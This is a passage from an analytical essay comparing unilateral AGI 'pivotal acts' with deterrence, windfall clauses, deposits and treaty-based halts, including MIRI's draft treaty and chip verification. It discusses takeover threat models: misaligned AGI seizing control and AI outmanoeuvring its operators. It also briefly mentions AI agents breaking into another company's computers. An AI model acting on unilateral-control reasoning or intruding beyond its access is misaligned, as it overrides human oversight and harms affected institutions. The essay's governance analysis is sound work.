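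If MAIM worked well, rivals would probably deter or stop a developer preparing a pivotal act. If MAIM were unstable because frightened governments acted on poor evidence, they could attack the developer even earlier, and could also attack an innocent company that resembled it. Protecting its data centres might not help the developer. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state which hardens its project and refuses to negotiate gives others ample confirmation of belligerent intentions. But a developer also has to harden its project to keep out thieves.

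Some objections to MAIM favour the lone developer. Rivals may not see the AGI coming, may not believe it matters, or may be too afraid of nuclear war to interfere. If a recursion takes only a few days, as Abecassis fears it could, a developer willing to act alone might finish before anyone reacted. These objections weaken the prediction that rivals would sabotage the project, so someone making the race argument can't use every criticism of MAIM.

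But rivals can make the plan more dangerous even if they are unlikely to stop it. Suppose they have a 40 per cent chance of noticing the project in time, a 50 per cent chance of daring to sabotage it if they do, and a 50 per cent chance of stopping it if they try. They will then stop only one project in ten. In another one in ten they will try and fail. The developer will then know it is under attack, and will have a strong reason to use its AGI before the next attempt, even if it hasn't finished testing it.

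Under mutually assured destruction, each side has a reason to wait because waiting is safe. A pivotal act threatens to remove that safety for the developer's rivals. Sabotage can't restore it unless sabotage is reliable and both sides can tell when it is needed, which seems doubtful at present. A developer can therefore reject mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a way to keep the peace and still treat the risk of sabotage as a reason not to act alone.

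## What can cooperation offer, and can it be enforced?

Cooperation might make waiting safe without relying on sabotage. An agreement could weaken the reasons to race by sharing the benefits of AGI, giving several governments a say over it, letting each side inspect the others, and binding the leader to the same rules as everyone else. Binding the leader matters most to the race argument, because a leader that restrains only its rivals is carrying out roughly the equivalent of a pivotal act.

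### Is a rival bound to race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. For much of the paper they grant that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. They then list five ways in which it could lead to catastrophe:

- a misaligned AGI takes over;
- people misuse an aligned one to dominate the world;
- a rival starts a preventive war;
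- a series of disruptions brings down one social system after another;
- people hand over more and more decisions to AIs until they can't take them back.

Aligning the AGI prevents only the first. A developer that won the race with a perfectly obedient AGI would still face the other four, perhaps years later and with more powerful systems. Some remedies, such as passing laws or reaching a settlement with China, take time that a race doesn't allow.

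Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of this research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which helps only if the developer can stop when the answer is yes. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. (AIs that speed up development might speed up safety research too, but a developer in a race would be tempted to use them for other work.)

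Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how these points change the game by starting from a prisoner's dilemma and revising its payoffs three times. One country's payoffs are as follows:

| Choices | The case for racing | Counting the dangers of a race | Doubting that the winner will dominate | Counting the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
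| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is a trust dilemma, in which a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. In the column before it, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The conclusion therefore depends on the final revision, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers, not their exact values. But that order changes in favour of restraint only when they add the benefits of cooperation, which a supporter of racing would dispute.

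Their better argument is that a country can influence whether its rival races. They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that will race no matter what, because they don't think such a rival exists. A country that races persuades its rival that it must race too, while one that holds back can still offer a deal or threaten sanctions.

This can make restraint worthwhile even with the payoffs in the first column. Suppose the rival sees what the country does, and holds back 90 per cent of the time if the country holds back but only 10 per cent of the time if it races. Holding back is then worth 2.7 and racing 2.2. If the rival instead holds back 60 and 30 per cent of the time, racing is worth more, at 2.6 against 1.8. With those same percentages and the payoffs in the last column, holding back is worth 3.0 and racing 1.6. So a country that doubts the benefits of cooperation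 needs a lot of influence over its rival before restraint makes sense.

In mid-2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved between companies and countries, and many developers published their models. Their claim is harder to maintain now, at least as a description of what leaders say. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is beating China.

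### Sharing the prize and paying for the risk

Tan, whose model treats the rival's deployment as given, looks for ways to change what each side gains by going first. One is a windfall clause, an agreement that whoever builds AGI will pass on part of the proceeds. If the follower's share is S, neither side gains by deploying before it makes sense for both of them together once S reaches (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D). In the earlier example, with an investment of 10, a catastrophe that costs each player 200 and a 0.8 chance of a safe AGI, the required share is 40/90, or 44 per cent, and deployment makes sense for both together when the AGI is worth 112.5. If the catastrophe would cost each player 400, the share has to rise to 47 per cent.

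That is a lot to ask of a winner, and a smaller share would leave some of the pressure to race. The winner would also have to keep sharing after it had become too strong for anyone to force it to. Even then, sharing the prize would not remove the saviour premium.

Tan's other proposal deals with this better. A regulator would require any developer to pay a large deposit before deploying an AGI, and would keep it if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to come before any disaster because nobody would be left to collect it after an existential catastrophe. Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, which is 400 in the example. Tan concedes that no company or state could raise that much if the catastrophe were global ruin.

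But this formula counts the deposit as lost only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. Under the rule that Tan describes in words, an uncertified developer loses the deposit even if the AGI is safe. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 80 has the same effect as a deposit of 400 under the formula. A deposit of 80 would also stop the developer that rates its own safety at 0.80 and its rival's at 0.70 from deploying without a certificate, unless the AGI was worth more than 87.5.

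Even 80 is twice the value of the AGI in that example. The scheme also needs someone who can certify an AGI and someone who can keep the money. A court could hold a company's deposit, but it is hard to think of a custodian who could withhold one from a superpower with an AGI. Tan also admits that a leader might regard the lost deposit as a fair price for dominance.

### A halt by treaty

Countries could remove the prize altogether by agreeing that nobody will build a superintelligence for now. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer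 performs:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- A developer that wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must show inspectors its code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both agree in writing.
- Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission.
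- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip, of which 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Countries have 120 days to find such groups and move them there.

At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and a small company couldn't quickly exceed the main limit of 10^24. That limit is still strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but their developers couldn't make large improvements to them.

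The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. Their reason is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 4 × 10^22 in three years, and ordinary computers would eventually be enough. They think at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This may be the hardest part to accept, because it involves asking what people are thinking about, which counting chips does not.

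An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the coalition, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

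Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean the United States giving up its lead. They estimate that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries made a pact that nobody enforced elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. They see no political will for the treaty at present and suggest building up to it with smaller steps, such as openness about AI projects.

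Others would set looser limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four set a ceiling for training, ranging from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP to 10^27. One of the looser plans is Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), in which an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee AI. Hardware would report its use to the agency, which could lower the limit as algorithms improved. Members would get technical help, and countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips. A limit a thousand times higher than MIRI's leaves room for much more useful AI and is easier to police, but it is also more likely to let somebody build an AGI by mistake, since nobody knows how much computation that takes.

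### Building one AGI together

Governments that want AGI but fear a race could build it jointly. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would fund the project together, share the benefits and ban all other such work, though companies could still make narrower systems. The consortium could take its time over safety because no legal competitor could overtake it. Much like a pivotal act, MAGIC would end all rival projects, but it would do so with its members' consent. Hausenloy and colleagues left open whether such a ban was politically possible.

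A more modest version would follow Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, so a commercial venture is a better guide than the Manhattan Project. The United States founded Intelsat with a group of mostly Western countries in 1964. Members received votes in proportion to their investment, and the American company Comsat began with about 61 per cent. A permanent agreement later capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. The United States kept a leading role and gained its allies' money and markets, while the allies got a service they couldn't have built alone.

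A leader might accept such terms because a majority stake would require the United States to give up far less than MIRI's treaty would, and its allies would have less reason to start their own projects. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. China would probably see an AGI venture with an American majority and no Chinese members as a better-funded American project.

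Two companies could also cooperate without any government. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The details would be worked out case by case, but the charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

The saviour premium could also be a reason to keep this promise. The developer that gives itself a 0.80 chance of success and its rival 0.70 expects to lose 50 by going first and 60 by following. If its safety researchers could raise the rival's chance to 0.85, it would expect to lose only 30 by following. Leaving the prize aside, helping is better than racing if it raises the rival's chance above 0.75.

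However, OpenAI alone decides whether a rival counts as value-aligned, and the founders' emails about Demis Hassabis show how harshly developers can judge one another. A rival would be unwise to slow down expecting OpenAI's help. The clause also doesn't specify what the winner must do in return, so a company that honored it could end up helping someone else gain sole control.

### What could inspectors miss?

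All of these plans except the charter's clause depend on knowing that nobody is building an AGI in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job of checking this into three tasks: making sure that chips in known facilities aren't used for anything forbidden, keeping new chips from disappearing, and finding chips that are already hidden.

Inspectors should be able to manage the first task. They could combine cameras, power measurements and special features in the chips, and rerun parts of a declared training job to see if the results match. If they were still in doubt, they could switch off the building. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the special memory those chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

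Finding hidden chips is much harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has located data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner doesn't always reveal where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number unaccounted for to perhaps a million.

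Satellite images can help find large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about ten megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. In one test, a computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. A government trying to hide a site could conceal a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten write that they can't rule out even secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

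MIRI's draft treaty requires countries to declare any site with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is about 600 times larger than that. To find undeclared sites between those two sizes, inspectors would depend on sales records, spies and informers.

Informers could be valuable in exposing hidden sites. Suppose a hundred people know about a site, and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reporting it in any year. The site then has only a 5 per cent chance of staying secret for three years. If fear of the police cuts each person's yearly chance of reporting it to one in a thousand, the chance of secrecy rises to 74 per cent. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a secret programme to make them. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, but Western governments learned its true scale only after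 one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

### What would a cheater gain?

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a year, more than a hundred times MIRI's limit. Going by outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, that is enough to train only about six models of its size, and GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, was not AGI. A cheater using today's methods might therefore gain very little. The site would become more dangerous if secret research continued to make training more efficient, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips.

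Whether a country gains by cheating also depends on what happens if it is caught. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 5 to a country, cheating undetected is worth 10, and getting caught is worth 1 because the race begins again. The country should keep the agreement if inspectors have more than a 56 per cent chance of catching it in time. If undetected cheating could bring dominance worth 50, the inspectors would need a 92 per cent chance. The bigger the prize, the better the inspections have to be, so an agreement is easier to enforce while everybody is still far from AGI.

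A country could also cheat openly by sending the inspectors home. MIRI's draft would leave the country's data centres standing, and Scher and colleagues accept that it might then build a superintelligence quickly. If countries dismantled their chips and factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling them because that would also end the safe uses of AI. They rely instead on other members to react fast enough.

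The weakest part of most plans is the response to a detected violation. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and leave the response to others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few concrete enforcement proposals exist and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Scher and colleagues begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then allow members to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. Using those means against the United States or China would come close to MAIM, with all the dangers of attacking a nuclear power.

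The attackers would at least know more. In the earlier example of spies watching a rival's AI project, only 27 per cent of alarms were real. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms from 5 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, 79 per cent would be real. An agreement also gives an innocent country a way to prove its innocence before anyone attacks it. Enforcing a treaty by threats therefore seems safer than making threats without one, even though the final sanction might be similar.

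### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, which no other country had. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no great power could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

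Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then agree on controls. The Americans wouldn't disarm before they could inspect the Soviet Union, and the Soviets wouldn't let inspectors in while the Americans still had the bomb. In July the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, which probably made agreement harder. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never put into effect.

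The Baruch Plan asked the follower to bind itself first and trust the leader to do so later. A leading AI developer could make a similar offer, promising to hand control to the world after it had finished its AGI and stopped everybody else. A rival would have reasons to refuse similar to the Soviet Union's. But the Baruch Plan might have failed on any terms, because Stalin was already building his own bomb and had little wish to let foreigners inspect his country.

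A halt on AGI has an advantage over the Baruch Plan because nobody has an AGI to give up yet, and both sides can stop on the same day. MIRI's draft treaty also gives each superpower the veto that Baruch wanted to take away. The veto makes the treaty easier to sign but harder to enforce, since the coalition couldn't act collectively against either superpower. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and threats.

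The strongest countries have sometimes agreed to limits that worked against them. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships, although the United States could probably have outbuilt all the others. The treaty held for more than a decade, until Japan decided to leave. Scher and colleagues also point to hundreds of inspections under the START I treaty on nuclear missiles, and to more than 700 nuclear facilities that international inspectors monitor. They sensibly add that these precedents show only that governments will accept such measures, not that the measures would stop a superintelligence. A country also had less to gain from breaking these treaties than it might from breaking an agreement on AGI, because a navy takes years to rebuild and a few more nuclear bombs would not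 give it control of the world.

### Who would control the controllers?

A successful joint project would have the same overwhelming power as a successful lone developer. MAGIC's members would need to stop its staff, its director or the country hosting its computers from seizing the AGI. The host country is the greatest worry because it has soldiers nearby. Members could split the keys needed to run the AGI, so that no government could use it without the others. This would protect members from one another but not from a misaligned AGI, and with only one project, nobody outside it would have a system able to resist that AGI.

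A body that enforces a halt would have less power than one with AGI. But it would still know where every large group of chips was, approve research methods and keep track of scientists, and a government could use the same information against its critics. Scher and colleagues concede this danger but argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever builds the first aligned superintelligence may leave one to ten people in control of it. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near. If it is fifty years away, the treaty would impose its burdens for a long time to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

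Countries outside a coalition might react to it much as a rival would react to a lone developer. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to follow if the United States and China lead, in return for security guarantees and access to AI, or under sanctions if necessary. Most probably would, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea withdrew from it, and all four now have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues say that members must treat an outsider's superintelligence as a danger comparable to a large nuclear war. A nuclear-armed outsider would see that policy as a serious threat.

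The strength of the race argument depends largely on whether the coalition is itself building AGI. If its members have really stopped, an outsider that also stops loses nothing relative to them, and it could join and check that they have stopped. If the coalition is building AGI, as MAGIC or an Intelsat-style venture would, an outsider that stops puts itself at the members' mercy. The race argument therefore applies almost fully to an alliance that builds AGI without China, and much less to a halt that covers everyone.

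### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

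The companies thus agreed most readily on the step that each could take alone and that would slow it down least. Outside evaluators could still help by supplying the independent evidence of safety that rivals lack. Coordinating the pace of development is harder, partly because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law unless a government approves.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about stopping its development. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Berkowitz points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

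In a speech on 10 November, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. He also said nobody should have illusions about their differences. At the September meeting, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

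Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later in November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. The agreement would go further than Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Biden's government put that understanding in writing. Inspectors cannot check compliance with an oral promise that one side has described on television.

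In Shenzhen, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, while calling for care. That seems to rule out a treaty like MIRI's for now. Some American politicians do want restrictions. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, one of the three people who proposed MAIM and now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than people.

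None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI either country may build, how fast, or with how many chips. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If a swarm of American agents broke into a Chinese company's computers, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's, Washington could explain that the break-in was an accident before Beijing decided it was an attack, but Beijing would have to believe the explanation.

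Small agreements sometimes lead to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They had also come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous October, which had given both leaders a strong reason to negotiate.

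## When would acting alone still be the better choice?

Defenders of the pivotal act can reply that no government is offering cooperation on the scale required. If that is still true when a company first builds an AGI it trusts, a treaty won't be an option, and the company will have to either act alone or wait and hope that the other projects turn out to be safe.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks nothing weaker will do

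In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that developers can't escape the danger by refraining from building AGI. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the big developers hold back together, weaker ones will gain that ability later, unless hardware and software progress stops completely worldwide.

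Yudkowsky doesn't think a weak, harmless AI would help. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one won't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory, his stock example of a careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later. He therefore thinks the leader has to do something big with its AI. He is sure there is no "pivotal weak act", a job that a harmless AI could do and that would still stop everyone else. People can't do that job themselves because their opponents are about as capable as they are. An AI that can overcome those opponents must be able to do things its makers could never have worked out, which makes it dangerous if anything is wrong with it.

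This is a good argument against hoping for one clever trick, but it is less convincing against several modest measures taken together. An AI that was good at finding hidden data centres could make a treaty easier to enforce, even though it wouldn't end the danger. One of Critch's readers complained that talk of pivotal acts rules out such measures from the start, such as a process with an 80 per cent chance of getting a fifth of AI developers to take safety seriously each year. The reader thought much of the disagreement came from a prior belief about whether the world changes abruptly or through many small shifts.

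Yudkowsky's premises also suggest that the pivotal act is unlikely to succeed. The developer has to get alignment right on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try", without a rehearsal or a second attempt. He would accept an AGI with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks humanity isn't on course to achieve even that. Critch agreed with him that no weak pivotal act exists, and took this as a reason why no single group should attempt a strong one.

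### Wentworth's replies to Critch

Critch hoped that developers could show outsiders what their systems can do and so get help with regulation. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied that governments haven't banned gain-of-function research, even though people know what a plague looks like, scientists have demonstrated frightening results, and there are plenty of ideas for rules. He expected AI to be harder to ban, because its central problems are hard to notice and there is far more money in it.

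The record on gain-of-function research is slightly better than that. The US government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014 but resumed in 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries such as China, and a pause at home until officials had written new rules. But these measures limited only one government's funding, and a later president can lift them, so on balance they support Wentworth.

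Another reader thought governments might react more strongly to AI, because a convincing demonstration that it could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself. Someone replied that COVID-19 had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China, and that this hadn't led to a ban either. Governments do sometimes restrict a profitable technology everywhere, as they did with ozone-depleting chemicals after the Montreal Protocol of 1987. But manufacturers could replace those chemicals, and nobody has a harmless replacement for AGI.

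Wentworth's main complaint was that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them to the problems of acting together. He argued that anyone who prefers acting together must believe either that a lone pivotal act would be so bad that avoiding it is worth a much higher risk of extinction, or that aiming for a lone act wouldn't reduce that risk much more than aiming for a joint one. He assumed that most opponents held the second belief, and he thought it was wrong. He estimated that aiming to act alone increases the chance of carrying out a pivotal act by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others react. Critch replied that Wentworth was still neglecting the harm that intending to act alone does before the act itself.

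Wentworth also compared the act to releasing a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. If it worked as advertised, he would obviously release it, because official approval would take a decade or more and people would keep dying in the meantime. Many people would probably agree. But the example assumes that the virus works, and a developer preparing a pivotal act can't be sure that its AI will work as advertised.

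Another defender of pivotal acts cites the early pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration kept many laboratories from using COVID-19 tests it hadn't approved. This reduced the harm from bad tests, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a careful AGI project that adds committees and approvals might do no damage itself but be too slow to stop a careless project from doing damage.

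### Putting numbers on the choice

Suppose a developer decides to act alone. Let a be the chance that it carries out the act, s the chance that its AI is safe when it does, and b₁ the chance that humanity survives the hotter race that is left if it doesn't. Humanity's chance of survival is then:

a·s + (1 − a)·b₁

If the developer works for an agreement instead, let c be the chance that the agreement holds, g the chance of survival if it does, and b₀ the chance of survival if it fails. Humanity's chance of survival is then:

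c·g + (1 − c)·b₀

The race argument says that b₁ is lower than b₀, because the plan to act alone makes rivals hurry. With invented values of 0.3 for a, 0.6 for s and 0.2 for b₁, acting alone gives a 32 per cent chance of survival. If g is 0.8 and b₀ is 0.3, cooperation gives 30 per cent plus half of c, so it is better once c exceeds 4 per cent. Other values move that threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Survival if the developer acts alone | Cooperation is better if its chance of holding exceeds |
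|---|---|---|
| No change | 32% | 4% |
| The developer carries out the act 60% of the time | 44% | 28% |
| Its AI is 90% likely to be safe | 41% | 22% |
| The plan doesn't make the race worse (b₁ = 0.3) | 39% | 18% |
| A failed agreement is as bad as a failed act (b₀ = 0.2) | 32% | 20% |
| A working agreement gives only a 50% chance of survival | 32% | 10% |
| The developer carries out the act 10% of the time | 24% | Better even at zero |
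| Its AI is 30% likely to be safe | 23% | Better even at zero |

Cooperation can be better "even at zero" because a developer that fails to get a treaty has at least not frightened its rivals.

If Wentworth is right that a is a hundred times larger than c, then c is 0.3 per cent in the example, and acting alone wins by less than two percentage points. But if the developer has a 10 per cent chance of carrying out the act and an agreement has a 0.1 per cent chance of holding, the ratio is the same and cooperation wins, by 30 per cent to 24. With c close to zero, acting alone is better only if a is above 25 per cent. So Wentworth needs to show that a lone attempt has a good chance in absolute terms, not just a far better chance than a treaty.

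He said his estimate allowed for other people's reactions, but those reactions also affect what happens if the developer never gets to act, which a comparison of success rates leaves out. The ratio would be enough if the plan added no danger. With b₁ and b₀ both at 0.3, for example, acting alone is better whenever c is less than 60 per cent of a. The ratio would also be enough if everyone were going to die anyway. With b₁ and b₀ both at zero, acting alone is better whenever c is less than 75 per cent of a. People who are very pessimistic about the default outcome have little to lose from a more intense race, which may be why they tend to find the pivotal act attractive.

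The developer's AI also needs to be much safer than everyone else's. Suppose alignment turns out to be easy, so that the developer's AI is 90 per cent likely to be safe, but other projects are also fairly safe, with b₀ at 0.7 and b₁ at 0.6. Acting alone then gives a 69 per cent chance of a safe outcome, slightly worse than an agreement that is certain to fail. The case for acting alone is strongest when the developer knows how to make a safe AI and its rivals don't. Believing this is also what produces Tan's saviour premium.

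The formula treats a and s as independent, although a developer can raise one in ways that lower the other. A developer that skips tests might raise its chance of acting in time from 30 to 40 per cent but lower its chance of having a safe AI from 60 to 40 per cent. The chance of survival would then fall from 32 to 28 per cent.

### What happens the day after?

The formula also assumes that a pivotal act by a safe AI ends the danger for good. But hostile governments could rebuild the chip factories, and one reader told Wentworth that the AI would therefore need to be able to defeat every army on Earth. The team would then have to become the government or persuade existing governments to accept its plans.

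Wentworth agreed about the factories, but he didn't think military power was strictly necessary. An AI might use propaganda to avoid angering governments, or it might release tiny machines that destroy GPUs, do almost nothing else and are very hard to eradicate. He offered these only as illustrations. The reader answered that people would find chips that the machines didn't recognise as GPUs, and that winning over the world by propaganda was just another way of taking charge of it.

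The result would change a lot if the industry were rebuilt. Suppose the act has a 50 per cent chance of lasting and, if it doesn't last, the race resumes with the same 20 per cent chance of survival as before. In the original example, acting alone then gives about a 25 per cent chance of survival instead of 32. Even if an agreement had no chance, the act would need an 86 per cent chance of lasting to match the 30 per cent chance of survival from not attempting it.

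It is unclear whether an AI that can hold off governments would be any easier to align than one that could safely run the world. Defenders of the pivotal act have usually said that a limited task is much easier. Their standard example is an AI that makes two strawberries identical down to the cells and then stops, without doing anything harmful. The task needs great engineering skill but no understanding of what humanity would want on reflection. A developer that could use such an AI to build its device, and then switch the AI off, could avoid the hardest part of alignment. Some researchers hope for an even narrower AI that is superhuman at nanotechnology but no better than people at other dangerous tasks. Others expect that an AI able to design nanotechnology would already be far better than people at hacking, and able to model and outmanoeuvre its operators.

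An AI that keeps dozens of governments from rebuilding can't finish its task and stop, as the strawberry AI can, because the governments will keep trying new things. It has to recognise chips that don't look like GPUs, tell a hospital's computers from a secret AI project, and decide how much force to use against people who resist. That requires judgement about human affairs over many years, so the task seems much closer to running the world than to making strawberries. An AI with the limited task is easier to align only if governments accept the result, which they would be more likely to do if they had agreed to it beforehand.

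### MIRI's change of plan

MIRI, the institute most closely associated with pivotal acts, used to recommend that developers build systems with only the capabilities needed to end the period of acute risk. It changed its strategy in 2023. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its main policy aim is now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it away from malicious or careless users. The *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments.

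MIRI lowered its estimate of s in the formula and raised its estimate of c. The lower s could be enough to favour cooperation, even without any optimism about treaties. Suppose the developer's AI has only a 5 per cent chance of being safe, and humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving the more intense race and a 2 per cent chance of surviving the ordinary one. Cooperation is then better if it has more than about a 0.3 per cent chance of holding. A halt also has the great advantage that it can work without anyone having to align an AI.

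MIRI no longer pins its hopes on a developer carrying out a pivotal act, but it still sees a role for force. *The Coalition* (2025), which explains the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, presents the signatories as a defensive military coalition. It cites former enemies who united against an urgent common threat as a better comparison than nuclear non-proliferation. Someone more confident about alignment could accept MIRI's reasoning and still prefer a pivotal act, so the change of plan doesn't refute the case for acting alone. But people who had argued for years that such an act was necessary now think governments have a better chance than a developer, and they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the prospects of diplomacy.

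### Is anyone far enough ahead?

A lone developer needs time to test its AI, prepare a way to stop the other projects, and use it before one of them catches up. OpenAI once had such a lead, when competitors needed about a year to match GPT-4 after its release in March 2023. Since then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each had the strongest public model at some point, so the lead of one American company over the next has usually been months at most.

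Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that every frontier model since 2023 had been American. By its measure, Chinese models had trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. In late 2025 it estimated that the best models anyone can download lagged the frontier by about three months on average. A developer with a three-month lead over the public would have very little time to stop every other project.

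These figures cover released models, so they could understate the lead of a developer that kept its AGI to itself. Competitors learn a lot from using a leader's products, so an unreleased AGI would be harder to copy, at least until someone stole it. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a lead of a few months will matter far more once AIs do all the research, today's gaps are also less discouraging for a developer that wants to act alone.

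But an AGI that thinks quickly would still have to wait for factories. A reader of Critch who had built hardware argued that pivotal acts depend more on time and materials than on intelligence. He wrote in 2022 that ordinary electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and some took over a year because of the chip shortage. Making a new chip from raw materials took roughly 14 to 24 weeks, and new designs tend to fail the first time. Three months of safety tests plus 24 weeks to make one new kind of chip would take longer than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average.

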